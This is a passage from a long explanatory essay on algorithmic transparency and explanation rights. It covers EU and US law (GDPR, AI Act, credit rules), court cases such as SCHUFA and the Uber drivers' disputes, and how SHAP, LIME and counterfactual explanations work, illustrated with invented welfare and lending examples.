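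A plain-language summary, by contrast, is more useful to the woman than to an inspector. The sentence "We use information about your household and income to choose claims for review" would at least prompt her to check what the office has recorded about her household, but an inspector could not use it to calculate an error rate.

A confidential inspection leaves the public dependent on the regulator. If the regulator announces only that the tool complies with the law, nobody outside can tell whether the inspectors ordered a random sample or only read the office's own test results. People who trust the regulator may be satisfied, but the announcement gives everyone else no reason to change their minds.

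Disclosures can leave both affected individuals and researchers without the information they need. Michigan uses AI to help process applications for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the state tells applicants it may verify their information through data matching and review. This notice is too general to help an applicant find a wrong record. Journalists at Michigan Advance learned that the state's "case reader" uses Vertex AI, a Google platform for building AI applications. The platform's name gives a researcher somewhere to start, but it reveals little about the case reader's accuracy because developers can build many different applications on Vertex AI.

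Some information does serve several audiences. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that organisations can publish error rates and the distribution of outcomes across groups without raising any legitimate concern about cheating or trade secrets. In the invented case, these figures would alert the regulator and inform the public. They would also help the woman a little, since a suspension is weak evidence against her if four out of five are mistaken, but she would still need the reasons for her own suspension.

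### Starting from the stakeholder

Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, turn this way of thinking into a design method. They object that researchers often invent techniques for explaining algorithms and only later ask whom the techniques might help. Their method reverses the order:

1. Identify the stakeholders, meaning everyone with a reason to understand the system.
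2. Choose each stakeholder's goal from six: validity (the system works as intended), trust, fairness, privacy, learning and support, or recourse (being able to act against a decision).
3. State the purpose as a question that the explanation must answer.
4. Only then choose a technical method.

The suspended woman wants recourse, so she needs to know what she must correct to get her payments back. For that she needs an explanation of one outcome, which specialists call a local explanation. The regulator's goal is fairness, and checking whether the tool wrongly suspends some groups more often requires a global explanation, which covers the whole system. Bell and colleagues sort laws in a similar way. The GDPR's right to a copy of one's personal data is local and concerns data, while New York City's requirement to audit hiring tools for bias is global and concerns outcomes.

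The method also identifies explanations that don't give their recipients the information they need. A lender may truthfully say that it rejected an applicant because of her age. This might help a regulator who suspects discrimination, but it doesn't tell the applicant about anything she can change.

Bell and colleagues illustrate the method with a tool at Portugal's national employment agency. The tool rates each unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high, and counsellors then assign people to services such as retraining or job-search training. The developers gave counsellors explanations produced with SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each factor raised or lowered a score. Officials at the agency received a bias audit of the whole algorithm. Nobody designed anything for the unemployed people, although someone rated low risk might want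 to contest the rating to get more help.

Even for the counsellors, the explanations increased confidence in the decisions but made the decisions slightly worse. Choosing the right audience doesn't guarantee that an explanation will help it, so designers have to test that separately.

The method is also limited as a guide to policy. Bell and colleagues address it to technologists, whom they consider best placed to make systems transparent because they have the skills and can do so at the lowest cost. But technologists usually work for the provider or deployer, which may prefer some questions to others. None of the six goals is to decide whether the system should exist, so a fraud-detection tool could satisfy all six even if voters would have rejected it.

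### The audiences in between

Published lists of stakeholders vary with their intended users. Data Responsibly's *Core Aspects of Transparency*, part of a course for organisations that build or use algorithms, lists five groups: technical practitioners, managers, affected persons, staff who use a system's output, and compliance officers, who include auditors and policymakers. It has no category for the press or the general public. CNTI's *Enhancing Algorithmic Transparency*, a policy primer about news on digital platforms, lists policymakers, researchers, journalists and the public. Several of the audiences in these two lists pass information on or act on it for someone else.

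A welfare office that buys its fraud tool must answer to claimants and regulators as the deployer, but the provider may hold the test results, the known weaknesses and the details of each update. The Houston school district was in this position with its provider, SAS. As a strict remedy, Cofone and Strandburg propose that policymakers could ban deployers from using an algorithm if they have no error rates for it, whether the provider withheld them or never calculated them, and require providers to supply these figures before anyone deploys their systems. This would give providers a commercial reason to disclose.

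The office's caseworkers also need to know how often suspensions are mistaken. A caseworker who knows that four out of five are mistaken has a reason to check the address record first, while one who assumes that most are justified will probably treat the woman as a suspect.

Researchers and advice organisations inform both the people who can change a process and the people going through it. The DWP's Targeted Case Reviews, for which it is testing AI, check whether Universal Credit claimants are receiving too much or too little money and look for possible fraud. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes a two-year study of these reviews by researchers at York Law School and the unit, which trains benefits advisers. They examined the rollout and claimants' experiences, and published a report in September 2026 on making the process fairer. They also commissioned a video and guides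 that advisers can share with clients.

Lawyers can obtain information that the organisation never chose to publish. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas analysed 71 American court dockets in which people contested decisions about disability, unemployment and food benefits. Some of the systems departed from the law because legal requirements had been wrongly translated into computer logic. A claimant who sees only her own result, or an engineer who does not know the statute, could easily miss such a fault.

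Each of these intermediaries has interests of its own. Cofone and Strandburg warn that anyone who supervises an organisation on the public's behalf may also fail the public. They advise watching how auditors are funded, and suggest that groups representing affected people should perhaps owe those people a legal duty of loyalty. CNTI notes that news publishers want to understand ranking algorithms partly to reach readers, so a newspaper investigating a platform may also be competing for a better ranking on it.

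### Whether anyone will look

All of this assumes that someone will use what an organisation discloses. In *Transparent to whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue that transparency cannot produce accountability without a "critical audience" of people informed enough to assess an algorithm and willing to challenge it.

The main example is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. The government made it open source so that anyone could explore its details, but the developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that openness made people less inclined to contest the results. If they were right, publishing the model increased its credibility without increasing the scrutiny that would have justified it. However, this is the developers' impression, and nobody compared how people responded to this model with how they responded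 to a similar closed one.

Expert reviewers can overlook problems in a model. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British government model for simulating pensions. The office was well qualified because it used the same type of simulation, but Kemper and Kolkman think this also made it unlikely to question the approach. Insiders may not fully understand a model either. A developer who worked on Pensim2 admitted to having no idea how its parameters had been derived.

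These are good reasons to doubt that publication is enough, but a disclosure can be useful even if few people read it. In the A-level case, a few analysts were enough. Most documents don't need to be read until something goes wrong, but someone competent must then have the time, money and motive to read them. A government that wants scrutiny of its fraud tool could publish the files and also pay for some of that scrutiny, for example by funding advice organisations or independent researchers.

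### Who should come first

In *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Eli Talbert, a data scientist at the US Special Operations Command, proposed separate names for two kinds of disclosure that are often both called transparency. "Audit transparency" gives regulators access to a system's design, training data and outcomes, while "operational transparency" shows the decision criteria to the people and businesses the system evaluates.

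Talbert would rely on audit transparency wherever people can improve a score without improving what it is meant to measure and have strong incentives to do so. Affected individuals should still learn that an algorithm was involved and which general categories of information it used, and they should have a meaningful way to challenge the result. Talbert concedes that challenges are harder without detailed information about how the system works.

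Regulators can do things that no individual can. In the invented case, only an authority with legal powers could compare everyone's records, order the random sample and make the office act on the results.

The usual objection is that regulators can be weak, with too few staff or too little expertise, or captured, meaning they come to serve the organisations they supervise. Talbert answers that publishing decision criteria would only shift enforcement to people who are not accountable for the outcome. On this view, it would be better to give auditors more authority, require deployers to report harmful disparities to regulators, and strengthen individuals' rights to challenge decisions. These reforms would be useful, but they do little for a claimant whose regulator is weak now.

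Cofone and Strandburg argue that governments, and to varying degrees companies, make algorithmic decisions as agents of the public, so the public needs to supervise them. They call public disclosure the "gold standard". They would give auditors, expert agencies and courts the information that would help cheats or competitors if it were public, or that few members of the public could interpret.

They also think that expert agencies are best suited to supervise private companies. A welfare fraud tool belongs to the government, so a public regulator would be checking another part of the same state. This can work, as it did in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, although the regulator did not uncover that scandal. The lawsuits that Gules-Guctas studied likewise show claimants contesting decisions themselves, but court records cannot show how many people lost benefits and never sued.

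The two positions also roughly match different styles of regulation. Talbert contrasts the EU's AI Act, which opens systems to regulators, with new American state laws that favour explanations for individuals. CNTI similarly distinguishes state-led models, meant to empower regulators, from market-based ones, meant to empower users. Europe as a whole does not fit this contrast fully, because the Austrian phone customer relied on an individual right under the GDPR.

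The clearest disagreement is over whether to publish outcomes by group. Talbert wants deployers to report statistically significant disparities to regulators and "not to the public", while Cofone and Strandburg would publish them. Cofone and Strandburg have the better argument. Knowing that the office suspends 10% of claimants born abroad helps nobody to cheat, since people cannot change where they were born. The fear of cheating is a much better reason to keep the exact points and cut-off confidential, because a dishonest claimant could use them to score just below the cut-off.

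It is harder to decide whether to disclose the reasons for individual decisions. Telling the woman about the old address record gives her what she needs and reveals only one factor, but claimants who compared enough letters could work out other factors. That risk is probably worth taking when the office has stopped someone's income, because without the reason they may never find the record they have to correct.

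## The right to be told and to get an explanation

In the invented welfare example, the woman whose benefits were suspended can ask why a tool picked her claim only if she knows the office used one. A right to an explanation is therefore of little use without a duty to tell people that a tool was used. EU law provides for both in the AI Act and the GDPR, but the provisions cover different systems and take effect on different dates.

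### Notice that a system is in use

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it covers AI that interacts directly with people, AI that generates synthetic content, systems that recognise emotions or categorise people by biometric traits, and deepfakes or AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The provider of a chatbot must design it so that users learn they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. A shop that uses cameras to read its customers' emotions must tell them.

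None of this would have helped the Austrian phone customer, who never dealt with Dun & Bradstreet's scoring system. Article 26(11) is meant for people in her position. It requires deployers of high-risk systems in the Act's listed uses to tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. The duty applies even if an employee signs off on the result. But the legislature postponed this and other high-risk rules to 2 December 2027. Until then, the Act requires a company to tell job applicants that they are chatting with a bot, but not that an AI system ranked their applications.

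The GDPR partly fills this gap. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person concerned, and Article 14 when it obtains the data elsewhere, as credit agencies usually do. Both articles require the organisation to disclose any solely automated decision-making that has legal or similarly significant effects, and to give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

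| Rule | Who must give notice | Who must receive it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Provider or deployer, depending on the system | People who interact with AI or encounter certain AI content | By the first interaction or exposure |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Deployer | People about whom a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions | No set moment; the duty applies from 2 December 2027 |
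| GDPR, Article 13 | Controller | People who supply their own data | When the controller collects the data |
| GDPR, Article 14 | Controller | People whose data come from another source | Normally within a month |

The GDPR duties have two weaknesses. First, the notice is usually part of a privacy policy, which a customer may have clicked past years before a company refuses her, so she probably won't remember it. Second, the duty to describe the logic is certain only for solely automated decisions. A welfare office whose caseworkers review each result may conclude that it needn't mention the tool. A better rule would require notice with the decision itself, while the person can still do something about it. Some laws, such as New York City's rules on automated hiring tools, require notice before the decision.

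### The dispute over the GDPR's wording

People disagreed from the start about whether the GDPR also contains a right to an explanation. Article 22 allows decisions based solely on automated processing only if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the basis is contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The article does not mention an explanation.

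Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, lists the same safeguards and adds a right to an explanation of the decision. Recitals are not binding, although courts use them to interpret the binding articles. Article 15(1)(h), on the right of access, is binding, but it refers only to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued that the GDPR contained no right to have a specific decision explained. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of why it reached a particular result. Their argument had three main steps:

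1. Only recital 71 mentions an explanation of a decision. The European Parliament had proposed putting one in the binding text, and the legislature left it out.
2. Organisations must give the information in Articles 13 and 14 before any decision exists, so it can only describe the system in general.
3. Article 15 uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, so it too must concern the system in general.

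Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year that the GDPR did provide such a right, whatever people called it. They argued that information is "meaningful" if it means something to the person who receives it and helps that person use other rights, including the right to contest a decision. People can make an access request under Article 15 after a decision has been made, so the same words can require more there than under Articles 13 and 14.

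They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation could be separated. The invented credit scorecard, which starts at 50 points, adds 3 for each year at an address and has a pass mark of 60, supports this doubt. An applicant who knows the formula and her own data can work out exactly why she scored 56. The point is weaker for a neural network because, although its code, weights and inputs also determine each result in principle, hardly anyone could extract a reason from them.

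Wachter and colleagues had the better argument about the legislative history, since the drafters could have written "explanation" into Article 22 and did not. Under their reading, though, people had a right to contest a decision but no guarantee of learning the reasons for it.

### How the Court of Justice settled it

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to decide whether the relevant decision was the credit agency's or the lender's. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their credit score. SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since its clients chose whether to lend.

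The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the client "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum on constitutional law, identifies two arguments in the ruling. The first relies on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. The second is that a narrower reading would leave people without protection, because the lender would have to give an explanation without knowing how the score came about, and the agency that did know would not have to give one.

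In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian phone customer's case, the CJEU settled what an agency must explain, which SCHUFA had left open. The customer had already won a ruling against the company, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing it declined to act. She challenged that decision, and the court hearing her challenge asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice.

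The CJEU ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. The court's press release describes this as an explanation of how the decision was taken "in respect of him or her", with the stated purpose of letting the person understand and challenge the decision. Selbst and Powles had defended this reading, which rests on the binding text of Article 15.

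Providing the algorithm alone does not meet this standard, because it is not concise or intelligible enough. According to Arthur Cox (2025), an Irish law firm, a detailed description of every step in the process would fail for the same reason. The company must state its criteria in simple terms. It may also have to disclose data it has created about her, such as her credit profile. The court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. For the scorecard, a sufficient answer might be: "We refused you because you have lived at your address for two years. Four years would have been enough."

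If a company objects that even this reveals a trade secret, the authority or court that receives the disputed information weighs the person's right of access against the company's interest. National law can't exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret. The CJEU did not say how much weight each side should get, so authorities must decide this case by case.

In the scorecard example, suppose the agency tells the applicant that she scored 56, that the pass mark is 60, and that two more years at her address would have been enough but one would not. She can work out that each year is worth at least 2 points and less than 4, but she learns almost nothing about late payments or the starting score. This explanation gives her the reason for the refusal and would be of very little use to a competitor, so the agency would have a weak case for withholding it. Whether to disclose the full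 table of points is harder to decide. She needs it to check the arithmetic, but a rival could use it to copy the product.

Arthur Cox advises companies that a good, simple explanation may spare them from disclosing technical details to a judge. If companies follow that advice, the ruling will lead them to give better explanations while disclosing few secrets.

Some people still fall outside these rules. If the phone operator had combined the score with its own assessment and given the score only moderate weight, Dun & Bradstreet could have argued that it had made no decision, and the operator could have argued that its own decision was not solely automated. It would then have been unclear whether either company owed the customer an explanation of the logic.

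### The right in Article 86 of the AI Act

Decisions that combine a tool with human judgement are the main subject of the EU AI Act's *Article 86*. Affected individuals may ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. Several conditions apply:

- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system in one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit or welfare. Critical infrastructure is on the list, but Article 86 excludes it.
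- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Other EU or national law can restrict the right. The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR will still govern most fully automated decisions.

Suppose a caseworker at the welfare office reviews the suspended claim and wrongly stops the payments for good. If the caseworker genuinely reconsidered the case, the woman can't rely on Article 22 of the GDPR. But if the tool counts as high-risk, Article 86 of the EU AI Act would require the office to tell her that the tool had flagged her claim, what part the flag played in the decision, and what else the decision was based on.

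The right is narrower than the GDPR's in two respects. First, it applies only to AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer how to produce their outputs. A fixed formula written by people, like the scorecard, probably doesn't qualify. Second, the person has to ask the deployer, which may understand the tool no better than the Houston school district understood its teacher ratings. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that help deployers interpret the output, but general instructions may not explain a single result.

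It is not obvious from the text when the right takes effect. Formally, Article 86 has applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, because the July 2026 amendments did not postpone its chapter. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes the systems listed in Annex III high-risk, is postponed until 2 December 2027. Until then, the right has no listed systems to apply to. Someone refused a job before that date could argue that the Annex III list is enough by itself, but to accept that argument, a court would have to treat a system as high-risk before the classification rule applied.

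Many people may be unable to use the right even after that date, because the exemption for systems already in use covers deployers' duties as well as providers' and appears to include Article 86. A bank that keeps an old credit model unchanged could owe its customers an explanation under the GDPR but not under the AI Act.

### Reasons for refusal in American law

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must state the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, whereas Europeans usually have to request an explanation. These rules apply whether a person, a formula or a neural network made the decision. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, stated that lenders could not use the complexity of their models as an excuse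 for omitting specific reasons.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets an applicant who learns which agency supplied a credit report get a free copy and dispute mistakes. A lender that used a credit score must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

The reasons can be very brief. Official commentary on the credit rules allows a lender to write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Someone refused under the scorecard would receive that reason without asking. In Europe she would have to ask, but the answer should let her understand how the company used her data, and she might learn from it that two more years of residence would have been enough. The American notice is more reliable, but the European explanation could be more useful, and a legislature could require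 both.

Two states have extended these rights beyond credit decisions. In 2025 California's privacy regulator completed rules on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. From 1 January 2027 businesses must give notice before using such technology, let people opt out, with several exceptions, and explain the logic and the outcome to anyone who asks. A business can avoid the rules by giving its staff real authority over the result.

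In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law that required reasonable care against discrimination and impact assessments. The legislature postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that applies from 1 January 2027. The new requirements resemble those for adverse-action notices, extended to areas such as jobs, housing and insurance. Deployers must give notice when they use technology that materially influences a decision in these areas. After an unfavourable outcome, they must describe the technology's role in plain language, and people can correct wrong data and seek human review.

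| Law | Does it cover decisions with real human involvement? | Does the person have to ask for the explanation? | What the person learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Not clearly | Yes | Which data counted and how |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | Yes | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US credit law | Yes | Sometimes | The main reasons, often in a few words |
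| California's rules | Mostly no | Yes | The logic and the outcome |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Yes, if the technology materially influenced the decision | No, for the basic description | The technology's role |

### The Uber and Ola drivers

The best-known use of the GDPR right came from ride-hailing drivers. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes three disputes. Six Uber drivers asked for their personal data and for information on how the company's systems affected matching, pricing and ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian competitor, brought a similar case. Four other Uber drivers challenged the company's decision to deactivate their accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud.

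The cases went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European base. In 2021 a lower court rejected much of what the drivers wanted, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with them and ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions.

In the deactivation case, Uber maintained that its staff had reviewed the fraud flags, but the court found that the company had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. This reasoning makes it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. It also puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the records.

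The drivers did not get the information immediately after winning. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not properly explained the automated decisions to some of the deactivated drivers, and set the accumulated penalties at €584,000. A union and a campaign group supported these cases, which few drivers could have pursued that far alone.

Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* offers one model for how detailed such an answer should be. It recommends that platforms explain the relative importance of each input, either by giving its exact weight or by marking it as high, medium or low. It also recommends that they say where the data came from and what authority and training the human reviewers have. A driver who learned that customer complaints were of high importance in fraud checks would know which records to look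 at first, but would still need the facts of their own case.

### The pending changes to the GDPR

The drivers wanted the data partly for a labour dispute, but the court rejected Uber's argument that this was an abuse of the right of access. Under current law, people do not have to justify an access request. In October 2023, the CJEU held that a German patient could demand a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible malpractice claim.

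In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the right of access as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Controllers would be able to refuse an access request or charge for it if the person was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". They would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive. The proposed recital also described overly broad requests as excessive, which is a problem for someone who doesn't yet know what data a company holds.

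A second change would affect Article 22, which lets companies automate a significant decision when this is necessary for a contract. At present, a company's claim of necessity can be weakened if a human could have made the decision just as well. The Commission would remove that argument. It would also rephrase the article from a right not to be subject to automated decisions to a list of conditions under which they are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, warns that automation could become the default in employment and credit, and human intervention could become a formality.

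Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. They concluded that the changes would have strengthened the companies' position. The companies could have objected that the drivers wanted evidence for an employment dispute, and Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts. This is a legal forecast by an institute that represents workers' interests, and nobody can know how the Amsterdam judges would have applied the new wording. But the difficulty is real, because workers often can't tell whether they have a claim until they have seen the data.

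Lawyers who advise companies are less certain that much would change. Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification GDPR and ePrivacy* calls the practical effect speculative. To refuse a request, a controller would still have to show that it was manifestly unfounded or excessive, although to a lower standard. The Commission says the simplification package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers the whole package and does not measure what companies would save by refusing access requests.

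The governments of the member states have moved partway towards the critics' position. A June 2026 draft of their negotiating position, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), drops the phrase about other purposes. Controllers would instead have to demonstrate an "abusive intention". It also restores the wording of Article 22 as a right. The draft keeps the rule that a company may automate a contractual decision even if a human could have made it, but adds that the company should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

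The draft's recital still leaves room for dispute about what counts as abuse. Its examples include requests made solely to obtain compensation for an alleged infringement, and requests intended to harm a court case. A driver who honestly wants to know why an app blocked their account is making neither kind of request, but a company's lawyers could argue otherwise, and the driver would have to spend time and money answering them.

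The proposals affect notice much less. The Commission would exempt some small, low-risk businesses from parts of Article 13 because it assumes that a craftsman's customers, for example, already know who is using their data and why. Neither the Commission's text nor the June draft extends this exemption to controllers that make automated decisions under Article 22.

The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that negotiations on a final text can begin only once the European Parliament also has a position. The Parliament was still discussing the proposal in November. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break your rights are not* attributes gaps in the committees' draft partly to disagreement between political groups.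 The existing rights therefore remain in force for now.

### Evidence instead of explanations

Even a clear explanation may leave a person unable to show that a decision was wrong. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) describes a loan applicant who is told that she was refused because her credit history is too short and her debts are too high. She understands the refusal, but can't check whether the lender assessed her data correctly, how it treated similar applicants, or whether different data would have changed the result.

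Stewart identifies five points at which a challenge to a decision can fail. The person may not know the reason for the decision, may know it but have no evidence, or may have evidence but nowhere to take it. A forum may exist but have no standards for deciding the appeal. Finally, the person may win and still have nothing corrected. Most explanation laws address only the first problem.

To see how much evidence matters, Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas including employment, credit, housing and public benefits. Stewart called access "partial" when the people challenging a decision could see outputs or infer patterns but lacked the inputs or the logic. A case counted as a success if it ended in a judgment, an order or a regulator's finding against the organisation, or in a settlement of at least $50,000.

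| Access to evidence | Successful | Unsuccessful | Still open | Success rate among closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Full access appears to do worse than partial access because of six cases against online platforms. The claimants in all six had full evidence but lost because an American law, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post. Every other closed case with full access succeeded.

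Cases with full or partial access would have a higher success rate than cases without access, however the open cases end. If every open case with full or partial access failed and every open case without access succeeded, the success rates would be 72% (101 of 140) and 64% (18 of 28), respectively.

Stewart acknowledges that this does not prove that access helps claimants win. People with strong claims or good lawyers are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. The classification method may also exaggerate the link. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such claimants probably already had better cases. One person classified all 168 disputes, and only 11 cases without access had closed.

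The case for the proposal therefore rests more on fairness than on these figures. Stewart would give people "counterfactual interrogation rights", which would let them submit altered versions of their own data and see whether the outcome changed. The organisation would not have to reveal its model. In high-risk areas, a licensed representative would run the tests for the person. Lawyers can already demand evidence during a lawsuit, but these rights would apply earlier, in the workplace disputes and administrative appeals where people contest most algorithmic decisions.

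The scorecard example shows what such a right could add. If the programming error imagined earlier makes the system subtract 3 points for each year at an address instead of adding them, the applicant with two years scores 44. An explanation that names "length of residence" would be accurate and sound reasonable, but it would not reveal the error. If she could test the system with ten years instead of two, she would see her score fall to 20 and have evidence of the error, even without access to the code.

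Such tests would not have solved the Houston teachers' problem, because each rating depended on every other teacher's data. An applicant who varies only her own file also can't discover discrimination if the system treats her group unfairly through data she doesn't know about. At the welfare office, unlimited tests would let a dishonest claimant search for answers that keep the score just below the cut-off. Limiting the number of tests, or having an adviser run them for claimants, would reduce that risk and still let the woman whose payments were suspended find out whether removing the old address record would have prevented the suspension.

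## How explanations are produced and whether they help people

An organisation that owes someone an explanation still has to produce it, and the method it chooses affects what the person learns. It can use a model simple enough to read, divide a score among the facts that went into it, or look for a change in those facts that would have reversed the decision. An invented lender can illustrate all three. It scores applicants with the following formula and approves anyone who reaches 60:

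score = 20 + 0.8 × income in thousands of euros − 10 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of €50,000 and one missed payment scores 20 + 40 − 10 = 50, so the lender refuses her.

### Reading the model itself

If the lender gives her the formula, she can repeat the calculation and work out the result for any other income or payment record, including cases the lender would not have thought to mention. This is easy because the formula has only two inputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that people can handle only about seven items at once. Designers of interpretable models therefore often limit the number of inputs or add another constraint, such as a rule that a higher income never lowers the score.

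Such models can still come from machine learning. A program called CORELS searches data for short lists of if-then rules. It produced three rules that predict whether someone will be arrested again using only age and the number of past crimes. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, reports that these rules are as accurate as COMPAS, the secret tool in the Loomis case, although COMPAS requires more than 130 factors.

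### Dividing the score among its inputs

When a model is too complex to read, developers often use attribution, which assigns each input a share of the result. The shares depend on what the result is compared with. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who earns €60,000, has missed no payments and scores 68. The applicant scores 18 points lower. Her income accounts for 0.8 × (50 − 60) = −8 points of the difference, and her missed payment accounts for the other −10.

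Now suppose the lender compares her with someone who earns €40,000, has missed no payments and scores 52. She is only 2 points behind. The missed payment still contributes −10, but her income contributes 0.8 × (50 − 40) = +8. Her income now counts for her instead of against her, although her finances and the formula are the same.

The calculation is harder when the effect of one input depends on another. SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, uses the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. SHAP starts from the reference applicant, switches to the real applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the score. It then averages the changes for each input over every possible order of switching.

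For example, the lender might subtract a further 4 points from anyone who has a missed payment and earns less than €55,000. The applicant would then score 46, which is 22 points below the reference applicant who earns €60,000.

| Order of the switches | Change due to income | Change due to the missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | −8 | −14 |
| Missed payment first | −12 | −10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −10 | −12 |

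The averages add up to −22, so the method accounts for the whole difference. Ten inputs would have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so software uses shortcuts or estimates. It also usually compares the applicant with a sample of people instead of one person, so someone has to choose the sample.

Another popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For the lender's original formula, it would give 0.8 points per €1,000 of income and −10 points per missed payment. These are rates of change, while SHAP's figures are contributions to a difference, so the two methods can correctly give different numbers for income.

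### Finding the nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to come out otherwise. To find one, software searches for the input x′ that is closest to the real input x and changes the decision:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to score(x′) ≥ 60

The applicant would reach 60 with an income of €62,500 or with no missed payment. Which change is smaller depends on how the lender weighs a missed payment against income. If the lender equates one missed payment with €10,000 of income, removing the missed payment is the smaller change. Raising the income is smaller if the lender uses €15,000 instead.

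The formula does not determine how to weigh one change against another, and people may reasonably disagree about it. Raising their income may be the easier change for someone expecting a promotion but impossible for someone on a fixed pension. In the pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), users often disagreed with the fixed weights that the researchers had assigned to different changes.

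The two counterfactuals also serve different purposes. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse, in which a person accepts the decision and tries to qualify next time, from contesting a decision as wrong. The applicant can't now make a payment she missed last year, so the counterfactual about it is poor advice. But if she paid on time and the record is wrong, it shows her that correcting the record would get her the loan.

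The lender could therefore give her any of these statements, all of them true:

| Statement | Choice behind it | What she might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Your income and your missed payment both counted against you." | Comparison with an applicant earning €60,000 | She has two problems |
| "Your income helped you, but your missed payment counted against you." | Comparison with an applicant earning €40,000 | A higher income would not help |
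| "We would have approved you with an income of €62,500." | A missed payment counts as more than €12,500 of income | She should earn more |
| "We would have approved you without the missed payment." | A missed payment counts as less than €12,500 of income | She should check the record |

A duty to give a true explanation leaves this choice to the lender. A lender that wanted to avoid disputes about its data could always cite income. Regulators could reduce this freedom by specifying the comparison group, or by requiring lenders to name any single recorded fact whose correction would reverse the decision.

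### Unstable, conflicting and manipulated explanations

With the lender's formula, anyone who earns more than €62,500 and has one missed payment also gets the loan. This isn't guaranteed with complex models. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives a loan example in which the usual reading of a counterfactual fails because the model lacks stability and monotonicity. If a model isn't stable, a small departure from the suggested values can lead to another refusal, and if it isn't monotonic, going further in the suggested direction can too. An applicant who is correctly told that an income of €62,500 would get her the loan might raise her income to €65,000 and be refused again.

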